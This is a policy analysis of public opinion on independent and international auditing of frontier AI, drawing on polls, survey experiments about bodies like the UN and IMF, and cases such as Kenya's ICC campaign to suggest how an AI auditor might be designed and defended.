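Most people support independent oversight of AI when asked about it in general terms. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that in July 89 per cent wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before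 deployment, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries in which majorities in every country favored an independent authority for generative AI, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to over 80 per cent in Britain.

How far American Democrats and Republicans differ depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll by an advocacy group, found them only two to six points apart on its main safety proposals, though Democrats were keener on international coordination. The gap was much wider in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, from February and March, in which 77 per cent of Democrats but only 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate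 AI.

Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that companies should meet safety standards, so these figures probably overstate how much people would sacrifice for those standards. A September 2026 poll for Politico made people choose between pausing and continuing the development of more powerful AI. In the six Western countries it covered, between 45 and 51 per cent chose the pause, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Nearly half of Trump's voters also said that the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

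AI is still a secondary issue for most voters. In October 2026, 21 per cent of Americans put it among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61 per cent chose inflation.

### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

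A conjoint experiment shows how much people care about each feature of a policy when they can't have everything. Researchers ask each person to choose between two invented proposals, whose features a computer picks at random. One might offer safety rules written by governments and agreed among many countries, and the other rules to promote innovation, written by technology firms for one country. Over thousands of choices, safety proposals and innovation proposals come with the same mix of other features, so if people choose the safety proposals more often, safety must be the reason.

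Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in their goal, who would write the rules and whether the rules would be national or international. The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose a proposal with the first feature than one with the second. Asterisks mark differences that chance could easily explain.

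| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over technology firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

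The preference for international rules is about a quarter as large as the preference for safety. It is absent in the United States and reversed in China. The survey was precise enough to rule out an American preference as large as Germany's.

These differences are easier to picture as votes. A gap of 12.5 points means people chose safety proposals 56.25 per cent of the time. But in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same goal, so the goal couldn't affect the choice and the rate was 50 per cent. In the other 57 per cent, where the goals differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 61 per cent of the time [(56.25 − 0.43 × 50) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 61]. By the same calculation, international rules would get about 53 per cent of the vote against national ones, but in the United States the vote would be tied.

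Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. International rules scored only 0.06 points higher than national ones, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4. Most people therefore seem willing to accept either kind of rule.

Their views on the form of regulation also seem weakly held. The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger for the last of the three subjects people saw than for the first, a change about as large as the average preference. The researchers had shuffled the order, so differences between the subjects can't explain the change. The preference for government over company rules also grew over the three subjects, while the preference for safety showed no clear change. Many respondents had probably thought about whether AI should be safe but not about who should ensure that it is.

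Fear of AI did little to make people favor international rules. Respondents who saw AI as a risk cared more about safety than those who saw it as an opportunity, but the two groups differed much less over who should write the rules and at what level. Attitudes to international cooperation in general mattered more. People who wanted their country to work with others, even at some cost to its sovereignty, preferred international rules. Those who disagreed had almost no preference either way, so no large group across the seven countries opposed them. A campaign that warned voters about dangerous models might therefore increase demand for safety rules without winning much support for an international auditor.

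Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary respondents with 1,632 people who had high incomes, a university education and professional or managerial jobs. This group cared less about safety and more about having governments write the rules, but its support for international rules was not significantly stronger. Few of these people are likely to be ministers or executives who would negotiate an agreement, so the comparison is weak evidence of what those negotiators want.

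The experiment didn't cover auditing frontier models. Respondents read about "rules agreed internationally by many countries", with no mention of inspectors, laboratories or a new organisation. Warfare is probably the closest of the three subjects, because a military system in one country can endanger people in another, as could a model that helps make viruses. The preference for international rules was strongest on warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing, but even there Americans had no clear preference.

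CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey of Americans from August 2025, found that majorities in both parties support an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. This can be reconciled with the previous result, because a person can support a treaty when a pollster proposes one and still be equally happy with a national law. So a poll showing majority support for an agreement on an international auditor wouldn't prove that voters would mind if their government stayed out.

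### Which kind of international agreement people prefer

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a second conjoint experiment, which compared hypothetical international agreements with one another. The experiment surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. The agreements had 40, 80, 120 or 160 member countries. The lead drafter was the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together. Enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent. The problems the agreements addressed ranged from autonomous weapons to the use of personal data.

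People in this experiment preferred agreements with many members, UN leadership and some form of enforcement. These preliminary results are a problem for some of the designs now under discussion. A small group of like-minded states could set up an auditor quickly, but agreements with few members were less popular. The founders could reduce this problem by publishing the terms on which other countries may join. Voluntary schemes would also lose support because they have no enforcement.

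People worried most often about weapons and job losses, but agreements to protect personal data won more support. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may expect international rules to work better for data. If so, an auditor would have to persuade the public both that a danger exists and that the auditor can do something about it.

Every proposal was international, so respondents could not choose to leave AI to their own country. UN leadership was more popular than leadership by the EU, China or the United States, but we can't tell from this how it would fare against a national regulator.

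### "None of the above" in the RAND survey

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, did offer national and international options together. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. They first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent answered 6 or more, and 48 per cent answered 10. The question gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples of a responsible entity, but did not mention an international one.

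They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who named an overseer, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues count "none of the above" as no opinion and conclude that many Americans trust multinational bodies to oversee AI effectively.

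Both steps are open to doubt. People who trust nobody on the list would also answer "none of the above", and the list had no separate "don't know". Both answers are common in other polls that separate them. A third of respondents in the Annenberg survey were not sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, and 17 per cent in Navigator Research's October poll trusted none of the regulators listed. The RAND result probably mixes the two groups. People without a view might accept the first reasonable proposal they hear, but people who distrust every institution will want evidence that a new auditor is different.

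The second problem is the phrase "manage and operate", since an auditor would do neither. A respondent who wanted American companies to run the models and foreign experts to inspect them had no way to say so. Some respondents may also have taken a "multinational partnership" to mean a group of large companies. The survey is therefore better evidence that Americans want monitoring than that they want a particular body to do it.

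Sargent and colleagues' most useful result for an auditor is that people who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership as overseer over "none of the above". They estimated that the odds of this choice were nearly three times as high for someone who rated monitoring at 10 as for someone who rated it at 5 (e^(5 × 0.208) ≈ 2.8), holding income, age, sex and views on American and Chinese leadership constant. The odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" were about three-quarters higher. People who worried about Chinese leadership in AI leaned toward the US government and private firms instead.

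### Polls that name an international body

In October 2026, Navigator Research asked the question more directly. It had Americans pick the three institutions they would most trust to regulate AI:

| Institution | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
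| An international organisation, such as one run by the UN | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

People chose an international organisation as often as the AI companies, although a Quinnipiac University Poll a few weeks earlier had found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. Because people could pick three institutions, even fewer would presumably have made an international body their first choice. The UN example may also have put off some people who would accept a different kind of organisation. Navigator Research published no earlier figure for the same question, so the poll can't show whether the events of the summer made Americans more or less willing to support international oversight.

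The popularity of independent experts is better news for an auditor, which would employ them. But respondents may have imagined American professors, and might feel differently about a treaty-appointed team with Chinese members.

The polls are discouraging for an industry-funded standards body. Verasight found that 43 per cent of Americans thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

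### Trust in the United States, China and the EU

Citizens outside the United States might have to rely on an auditor led by a foreign power. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries between February and May. It found that a median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the EU. In a different set of 25 countries in 2025, the EU came first, the United States second and China third. People in middle-income countries tend to view China more favorably than people in rich ones do, so the difference between the two results doesn't show that trust moved toward China in a year.

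The answers seem to reflect feelings about a country more than knowledge of its AI rules. Among Peruvians who liked China, 57 per cent trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 per cent of those who didn't. An auditor closely identified with one power would probably inherit that power's reputation, which varies by region. The Philippines was the only one of the 12 countries where people trusted the United States more than the other two, so an American standards body could not expect strong public support in most of them.

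In half of the 12 countries, people trusted their own country more than any of the three powers. About eight in ten did so in Pakistan and Bangladesh, but about four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. Where trust at home is high, an auditor could work through the national regulator and let local officials announce the results. An outside body might be more useful where trust is low, as the anti-corruption commission CICIG was in Guatemala.

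*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China, the two main home states of frontier AI developers. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. This strengthens the case for a shared auditor, though voters may object to inspectors from the other country.

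Li also found that people who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation had more trust in a wide range of institutions, including the rival's. Li suggests that talking about shared benefits may therefore narrow the gap, but some people may simply be more trusting in general, and a change of message wouldn't alter that. It is also doubtful that optimism about AI is enough, because people in China are far more optimistic than Americans, yet neither public prefers international rules. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which more than 90 per cent of people in China expected AI to make daily life mostly better, while only 36 per cent of Americans saw it as mostly helpful.

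### What a designer can infer

Support for checking powerful AI is broad, but people have weak preferences about which institution should do it, and support for international oversight is weakest in the countries where the developers are. A US president could join or refuse an audit agreement without defying public opinion. Advocates therefore can't count on voters to push a treaty through the Senate. They would have to win over senators in other ways, perhaps by showing them that the auditor would improve the reliability of the independent checks voters want.

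The survey results support combining national testing with international certification over creating an international inspectorate, because with that combination Americans would mostly see independent experts and an American agency at work.

Politicians in South Africa, India and Brazil could campaign more safely for international rules. Their governments have little power over AI developers, but public support could help them pay contributions and keep the agreement in force at home.

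Negotiators would learn more from a survey that described the deal they have in mind. None of these surveys asked Americans whether they would let foreign inspectors into an AI lab in California if the same inspectors could enter one in Beijing. A pollster could ask several thousand people in each country that question, randomly varying who employs the inspectors, what they may see, and whether the president can refuse them entry.

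## Which features and which voices change public support

Until pollsters ask voters about a specific audit agreement, the best evidence on how they might judge an AI auditor comes from experiments on older bodies such as the UN and the IMF. In the simplest design, researchers give one fact about a body to some people, chosen at random, and none to the rest, then ask everyone how much confidence they have in the body. Because the selection is random, the difference between the two groups' average answers measures the fact's effect. These opinions can affect a body's powers and budget. In an experiment described in *Public opinion and international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2025), national politicians took public opinion into account when deciding on both.

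### Procedures and results

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports one of the broadest experiments, which covered about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. The study divided both a body's procedure (how it works) and its performance (what it achieves) into democratic, technocratic (efficient and effective) and fair qualities. Participants read one favorable sentence, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, or no sentence if they were in the control group. They then rated their confidence in the body from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points each kind of sentence added, compared with the control group.

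| | Democratic | Technocratic | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Works in public: +0.43 | Decides promptly: +0.46 | Gives countries an equal say: +0.26 |
| Performance | Strengthens democracy inside countries: +0.53 | Solves problems: +0.37 | Spreads benefits equally: +0.38 |

The largest effect of reading one sentence about a body is about the size of the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF in the control group, which is a fair amount for one sentence. But the control group read no sentence, so some people may have responded just to hearing something nice about the body, regardless of what the sentence said.

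The results also varied by subject. For the IMF, every kind of sentence worked except the one about an equal say. For the UN's work on military conflict, only the two democratic qualities, openness and strengthening democracy, had a clear effect. For its work on climate change, nothing did. Each comparison used only part of the data, so it could have missed small effects. If people think of frontier AI as a security problem, openness is the most useful of these features for an auditor, because an auditor can't credibly promise to strengthen democracy.

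Real organisations combine good and bad features, so Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, ran a conjoint experiment in May 2019 with 2,044 Germans and 2,048 Americans. Each person compared four pairs of invented organisations and rated their confidence in each one from 1 to 9. The table shows how much each feature change raised or lowered confidence.

| Change in the organisation | United States | Germany |
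|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say, instead of only powerful countries | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| Information about decisions is public, instead of confidential | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| Decisions benefit all countries equally, instead of some more than others | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| It solves most important problems, instead of few | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| It has extensive power over members, instead of limited power | −0.22 | −0.18 |

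Extensive power lowered confidence, but by less than half as much as openness raised it. Having "some" power rather than "limited" power made no difference. This is encouraging for an auditor that can inspect and publish but can't stop a release. A neutral observer would probably say such an auditor has some power, though its opponents would call its power extensive. An earlier experiment on environmental bodies, by Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi, found no significant effect on average even from majority voting and automatic domestic enforcement of decisions.

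Americans who thought international cooperation was a bad thing did not react to how much power the auditor had, probably because they had already made up their minds. Weakening the auditor to satisfy its firmest opponents would therefore not be worthwhile, since it might win over some undecided people but few of those opponents.

Dellmuth and Tallberg predicted that Americans would give an organisation with the least popular features a confidence score of about 4.3, and one with the most popular features about 6. The German figures were almost the same. Part of the 1.7-point gap came from the organisation's purpose, which an AI auditor can't choose freely.

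Giving citizens a say had the largest effect, but the experiment didn't specify how they would get it. An AI auditor could hold public consultations on its standards, or ask a randomly chosen panel of citizens which risks it should test first. People can reasonably vote on how much danger to accept, but neither process should let them vote on the test results, which measure how dangerous a model is.

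People who trust an auditor more may not be more likely to support its decisions. Dellmuth and Tallberg's 2025 review describes experiments on the US Federal Reserve in which information about procedures affected trust in the central bank but not support for its policies. Information about performance affected support for the policies but not trust in the bank. An American who admires an AI auditor's open procedures might still object when a regulator blocks a popular model because of the auditor's findings.

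### Purpose and political ideology

In the conjoint experiment, Americans had 0.31 points less confidence in an organisation that fights climate change than in one that ensures peace and security. Germans had 0.40 points less confidence in one that promotes free trade and 0.27 points less in one that works on public health. In the United States, Republicans had less confidence in bodies that fight poverty or climate change, while Democrats had more in those that fight poverty and less in those that promote free trade. Supporters of Germany's two largest parties hardly differed from each other.

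People tend to trust bodies they think share their politics. In late 2022, about 12,800 people in Brazil, Germany, Indonesia and the United States placed the UN, the World Health Organization, the IMF and the World Bank on a left-right scale. Americans on average put all four on the left, and Indonesians put all four on the right. The further right people placed a body, the more confidence right-wing respondents had in it relative to left-wing respondents.

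The same people also read about invented bodies for migration, trade, climate change and peace-building. Telling them that a body would take a right-leaning approach raised confidence among people on the right relative to people on the left. Describing it as left-leaning made no such difference, probably because most people had already assumed it was. Dellmuth and Tallberg also review work by Koru and Mutz, who similarly found that Republicans in the United States saw even fictitious organisations as more liberal if told they were international instead of national.

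Many American conservatives would therefore probably assume, before an AI auditor had tested anything, that it leaned left. The auditor could weaken that impression by focusing on weapons, cyberattacks and model theft, which are closer to the "peace and security" that people in both countries liked. This is another reason for a closed list of risks. If the auditor later took up political bias in chatbots, it would confirm the suspicion for many conservatives, whatever it found.

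### Money and national influence

Americans are also sensitive to what a body costs them. In July 2020, Brutger and Clark (2021, *At What Cost?*) gave about 1,875 American adults a short description of the UN or the World Bank. Some also read how much the US government pays, which for the UN was about $10 billion, a fifth of the budget. Others read about American influence, such as the veto in the Security Council. Everyone then answered, on a five-point scale, whether US funding should rise, fall or stay the same.

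Information about cost lowered support for funding by 0.155 points, and about 7.5 per cent more people wanted a cut. Information about influence raised support by 0.101 points, though chance could explain a difference of that size (p = 0.074). Support among people who read both facts hardly differed from support among those who read neither. Reading both is closest to a real budget debate, in which one side talks about cost and the other about influence.

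The averages don't show that conservatives reacted better than liberals to news of American influence, by 0.54 points for the World Bank and a less certain 0.32 for the UN. Liberals tended to think that such influence made the bodies less fair. Brutger and Clark had expected conservatives to object more to the cost, but the objections came mostly from liberals. Donald Trump was president at the time, so some liberals may have disliked his influence in particular. Brutger and Clark doubt this, because liberals didn't trust the bodies less even though they saw them as less fair. The argument is reasonable, but repeating the survey under a Democratic president would be a better test.

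A levy on developers would avoid much of the cost problem, since taxpayers would pay little or nothing directly. Influence is harder to handle, because a permanent American seat with a veto would help sell the agreement to conservatives but could reduce support among liberals and abroad. Earlier research by Tana Johnson, which Dellmuth and colleagues cite, found that international bodies are seen as less legitimate when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. It would be safer to give the United States influence through rules that apply to every developer's home country, such as the right to test a model first or to delay a finding in writing for a limited time.

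### When the deciding vote is Chinese

People may accept a body's rules and still object to the nationality of whoever applies them. Han and Li (2024), in *Erosion of International Organizations’ Legitimacy under Superpower Rivalry*, tested this on 1,451 Americans in August 2020. Everyone read that another country had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, that the judges had split 7 to 7, and that the court's president had broken the tie against the United States. One group read nothing about the president's nationality, a second read that the president was Chinese, and a third read that the president was from Jamaica, Japan, Russia, Uganda or Britain.

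Respondents then said how far they agreed with four statements, such as "I believe the ICJ is necessary", and Han and Li combined the responses into an index of legitimacy. A Chinese president lowered the index by 7.4 points out of 100, and the share of people with the most favorable view of the court fell by nearly half. No other nationality, including Russian, had a clear effect. Han and Li conclude that Americans respond to a rival superpower and not to every unfriendly state. However, only a fraction of the third group saw the Russian judge, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

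The sample was younger and better educated than the American public. Han and Li found no sign that the effect varied with age, education or party. It was about the same size when they repeated the experiment with 659 Americans in April 2021, after Joe Biden became president. A Chinese judge made no difference among 667 people in Britain, who read that their own country had lost the case.

Racial prejudice doesn't explain the result well. In another experiment, reported in *Racial Representation and Leadership at International Organizations* (Chow, Han and Li, 2020), people judged a UN leader dealing with sexual abuse by peacekeepers to be more competent and trustworthy when the leader was described as East Asian than as African or white. The Chinese government's reputation seems to matter more. *How China’s Multilateral Engagement Shapes Threat Perception Amid Rising Authoritarianism* argues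 from a survey experiment that Americans see China's work in international bodies as an effort to undermine the existing order when they have its authoritarianism in mind.

For an AI auditor, the closest parallel to the court case would be a Chinese tester whose vote fails an American model. The experiment used an unusually dramatic case, so an ordinary Chinese member of a mixed inspection team would probably attract less hostility. Han and Li warn that a Chinese national who merely sits on a body's board may have a smaller effect. Nobody seems to have run the experiment in China with an American judge. But people in both countries trust the rival government least, so the Chinese public may be no more tolerant.

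The auditor could keep inspectors from both the United States and China without letting either country's votes decide a finding against the other's models. Suppose a panel of nine senior testers, including two Americans and two Chinese, votes on whether a model fails. A finding against an American model would stand only if it still had a majority without the Chinese votes. If both Chinese members voted with the majority, a 6–3 finding would stand at 4–3, but a 5–4 finding would be overturned at 3–4. The same rule would protect Chinese models from American votes. Because the rule would make adverse findings harder to reach, a finding overturned this way should lead to new tests, not a pass.

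Barring Chinese inspectors from American laboratories altogether would be simpler and more popular in the United States. But the Chinese government would then have to take American results on trust, which would remove much of its reason to join.

An auditor also has an advantage over a court, because another team can repeat a test. Han and Li estimate that about a third of the fall in legitimacy came from people thinking the ruling was less fair. If an American institute repeated a test that a model had failed and got the same result, it would be harder for people to keep thinking the audit was unfair.

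The audit body's director should come from neither the United States nor China. *China's Leadership of IOs* (Arias and Hulvey, 2024) found that Chinese leadership of the UN lowered its legitimacy among people in Brazil and France. American leadership did too, though Dellmuth and Tallberg's review describes that effect as weaker. A director from a smaller country would reassure people in the United States and China, as well as in countries aligned with neither.

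### Whether citizens just follow elites

All these experiments gave people facts they might never have looked for. In a survey of 51 countries between 2017 and 2020, about 30 per cent of people could identify where the IMF has its headquarters. An AI auditor would start out far less well known. A sceptic could therefore argue that its design hardly matters to the public, because citizens will take their view from politicians and other elites.

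Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication by Global Elites*, examined who can change public confidence in international bodies. In January 2015 they surveyed nearly 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States about the UN, the IMF, the WTO, the EU and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. Some read that their own government, civil society groups or the body itself had praised or criticised it, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated their confidence in the body from 0 to 10.

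Praise from civil society groups raised confidence by 0.36 points, and praise from the participants' own government raised it by about as much. When a body praised itself, confidence did not clearly change. Criticism from any of the three, including the body itself, lowered confidence. An AI auditor would therefore gain little by advertising its own merits. It would gain more from unpaid, unprompted praise by a consumer group or medical association that had used its findings.

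Dellmuth and Tallberg also conclude that critics have an easier task than defenders, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. On average, criticism lowered confidence by 0.28 points and praise raised it by almost as much, 0.24 points. The statistically significant gap of 0.52 points they report between the two shows only that praise and criticism had opposite effects. For civil society groups and governments, praise had the slightly larger effect. Critics may still have some advantage, since only criticism had a clear effect in Germany and several other studies in the 2025 review also suggest they do.

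Government criticism changed the opinions only of people who identified with a governing party. If that holds for AI, an American president who attacked the auditor would mainly sway supporters of their own party. The messages also had less effect in the United States than in the other two countries, perhaps because Americans listen more to their own party leaders than to the groups in this experiment. The messages changed opinions less often about the EU and NAFTA, which people had argued over for years, than about the UN, the IMF and the WTO. Few people would have a settled opinion of a new auditor, so the first descriptions they heard could influence them a good deal.

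Citizens also influence one another. Dellmuth and Tallberg's review describes experiments in Brazil, Germany and the United States in which participants changed their views of an international body after learning what other people thought of it, especially when those people were united in a negative view. A poll showing that most Americans disliked the auditor could therefore make it even less popular.

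Most people will hear about the auditor from someone with an opinion of it, but the auditor's design affects what supportive elites can truthfully say. In the 2016 experiment, plain sentences about working in public and deciding promptly raised confidence by 0.43 and 0.46 points respectively, compared with 0.36 points for praise from civil society groups in 2015. The comparison is rough because the countries and wording differed, but it suggests that a specific fact can be as persuasive as an endorsement, and a supportive senator could use both.

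### Whether a body can answer its critics

Self-praise by an international body may not raise public support on its own, but it may still help as a reply to criticism. *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* (Ghassim 2024) tested this in 2021 on more than 32,000 people in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Colombia, Egypt, France, Hungary, Indonesia, Kenya, South Korea and Turkey. The experiments covered the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization, and combined government criticism or citizen protests with the body's own statements or reforms.

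The statements and reforms did not raise support by themselves, but they generally cancelled out the effect of criticism and protests, which was limited to begin with and depended on the body. The ten countries did not include the United States or China. Some American evidence is consistent with these results. Americans who heard competing arguments about the International Criminal Court held more moderate views of it than those who heard only one side, according to research by Zvobgo that Dellmuth and Tallberg cite.

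An auditor should therefore spend little on promoting itself and keep a few people ready to answer attacks quickly. For example, if a politician said that foreign inspectors had copied an American company's model, the auditor could reply the same day that the model's weights had never left the company's building. The reply would help only if voters heard it, and supporters of the politician's party might well hear only the accusation.

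### How far the evidence carries over to AI

None of the experiments described here tested an AI auditor, so the last column of the table is a judgment about AI rather than a measured result. None measured opinion in China either. Most recorded what people said immediately after reading a sentence or two, and people's actions may be harder to change. In field experiments with more than 22 million Facebook users in five countries, appeals to the legitimacy of international bodies had little effect on whether people donated to them. Americans' views of existing bodies have also stayed fairly stable over the years, according to Koru and Mutz's repeated surveys of the same people.

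| Feature | Evidence | Countries tested | Likely transfer to AI auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting rules | Citizens having a say, instead of only powerful countries: +0.55 to +0.63 on a 1–9 scale. Equal say for countries: +0.26 on a 0–10 scale | US and Germany for the first; also the Philippines and South Africa for the second | Moderate. Public consultation on standards is feasible, but the US and China will want special rights |
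| Expert staffing | Little direct evidence. Prompt decisions: +0.46 on a 0–10 scale, but the sentence was about speed, not skill | US, Germany, Philippines, South Africa | Plausible but untested. In polls, Americans prefer independent experts to other regulators |
| Transparency | Working in public: +0.43 on a 0–10 scale. Public instead of confidential decisions: +0.46 on a 1–9 scale | All four for the first; US and Germany for the second | Good for budgets, votes and reasons. Dangerous test details must stay secret |
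| Fairness of results | Equal benefits: +0.38 on a 0–10 scale and +0.32 to +0.37 on a 1–9 scale | All four for the first; US and Germany for the second | Moderate. The auditor can apply one standard to every developer, but most of the burden will fall on two countries |
| Scope of authority | Extensive instead of limited power: −0.18 to −0.22 on a 1–9 scale. Some instead of limited power: no clear effect | US and Germany | Fairly good for an auditor that only monitors. A power to stop releases would probably cost support |

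## How politicians use international oversight at home

Politicians usually attack or praise an international body to get something from voters, rivals or parliament, and their reasons may have little connection to how the body behaves. National leaders have campaigned against such bodies, blamed them for unpopular laws, cited their rules while punishing critics, and stopped cooperating with them to look tough. They could use an AI auditor in the same ways, though its founders could make some of these tactics less attractive.

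### Campaigning against a court in Kenya

After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, political violence killed more than 1,100 people and drove over half a million from their homes. In 2009 the Kenyan parliament voted down a plan for a special court in Kenya, and several politicians said they preferred the International Criminal Court (ICC). The ICC's prosecutor then charged leaders from both sides, including Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, whose supporters had fought each other.

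Kenyatta and Ruto responded by running together for president and deputy president in March 2013 and presenting the charges as foreign interference. They won with 50.07 per cent of the vote, about 8,000 votes more than needed to avoid a second round. Kendall (2014) argues in *‘UhuRuto’ and other Leviathans* that having a shared enemy may have helped keep the election peaceful, but that the causes of the earlier violence remained.

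The two men could also point out that the prosecutor had opened the investigation without a request from any state or the UN Security Council, for the first time in the ICC's history, and that, as Kendall notes, every suspect before the court was African. Once in office, Kenyatta's government asked the Security Council to defer the cases and won support from the African Union. Witnesses and civic groups that backed the court faced threats. The prosecutor dropped the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014 for lack of evidence, and judges ended Ruto's trial in April 2016.

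Stephen Chaudoin studied the 2013 election to find out when an international body's announcements change what a government does. In his model, as Duck of Minerva summarises it, the body first decides whether to announce that a government is breaking its commitments. Two domestic groups, one for compliance and one against, then choose at the same time how hard to fight. The chance that the government complies depends on the two groups' relative effort.

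In a simple model with invented numbers, an announcement matters most when supporters and opponents are evenly matched. The model assumes that the chance of compliance equals the supporters' share of both sides' total effort. If each group weighs the effort of fighting against what it could win, that share equals the supporters' share of the total stakes. If both sides have 10 points at stake, an announcement that raises the supporters' stake by 20 per cent raises the chance of compliance from 50 to about 55 per cent (12 ÷ 22). If the supporters have only 1 point at stake against the opponents' 10, the same percentage increase raises the chance from 9 to 11 per cent, and the opponents fight about 16 per cent harder to protect their lead. If the supporters have 100 points against 10, the chance is already 91 per cent and barely changes.

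Chaudoin found a similar pattern in Kenya. In regions where Kenyatta had very strong or very weak support before the charges, his vote was close to what earlier polls implied. In regions where he had moderate support, the charges seem to have reduced it substantially. But they also brought Ruto's voters to his side, and a comparison between regions can't measure how much that helped him nationally.

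A reader of the blog objected that groups defending the status quo usually fight hard before an international body arrives, so its announcements mostly energise those groups' opponents. The post's author replied that nobody has reason to put full effort into defending something that is not under attack. Both points apply to American AI developers. They already lobby heavily in Washington, but a company that had just failed an international test would have a reason to spend much more.

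People who had experienced the violence were less receptive to Kenyatta and Ruto's message. *Allegations of Bias of the International Criminal Court Against Africa*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, describes an October 2015 survey of 507 Kenyans. People who called themselves victims or witnesses of the violence had nearly three times lower odds of agreeing that the ICC was biased against Africa. If 60 per cent of other Kenyans had agreed, for example, only about a third of victims and witnesses would have. Members of the two leaders' ethnic groups were more likely to see bias, but exposure to violence made a larger difference among them. Those exposed to it were 30 per cent less likely to see bias, compared with 22.5 per cent in other groups.

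The researchers interviewed people only once, almost eight years after the violence, so the survey can't show that experience changed anyone's mind. But it suggests that an international body can find defenders among the people it was set up to protect. An AI auditor would have few such defenders before a serious accident. Its best early defenders might be people who had lost money or medical care in an attack carried out with AI.

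Campaigning against the ICC suited Kenyatta and Ruto because the charges were personal and each man had a loyal following. Guatemala's president turned against CICIG, the anti-corruption commission, when he came under similar personal pressure. An AI auditor would examine companies instead of politicians, so such campaigns should be less common. But two American developers that normally compete could campaign together against an auditor if both had failed its audits.

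### Blaming the IMF for unpopular reforms

Some leaders prefer blaming an international body to opposing it. In *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003), the political scientist James Vreeland argues that governments sometimes borrow from the IMF because they want its conditions as well as its money.

Suppose a president wants to raise taxes, and the deputies who could block the plan would lose 5 points of support among their voters by passing it. If they would lose nothing by blocking it, they block it. The president then signs an IMF agreement that requires the tax rise. Rejecting it would now forfeit the loan and alarm investors, and the deputies might lose 7 points as a result, so they give way. The president can also tell voters that the IMF insisted.

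Vreeland's clearest case is Uruguay. President Luis Alberto Lacalle, whose party had no majority in parliament, signed an IMF agreement in 1990 although the country had ample foreign reserves. Proving that he wanted political cover is hard, because leaders who use an international body this way have reason to hide it. He may also have wanted the IMF's approval to reassure investors, regardless of opposition at home. The tactic also had limits, as about 72 per cent of voters chose to repeal key parts of his privatisation law in a 1992 referendum.

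Blaming an international body for a policy works best when a leader already wants the policy, other politicians can block it, and those politicians would lose something by defying the body. An AI auditor that could only publish reports would be a weak excuse for an unpopular law. It would be a better excuse if other countries barred models that failed its tests from their markets. A minister could then tell a powerful developer, and the legislators who defend it, that the government had no choice.

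Vreeland also found that IMF programs slowed economic growth and shifted income from workers to owners of capital. A government can therefore use an international body as cover to favor one group at another's expense, and the body gets the blame for the government's choice.

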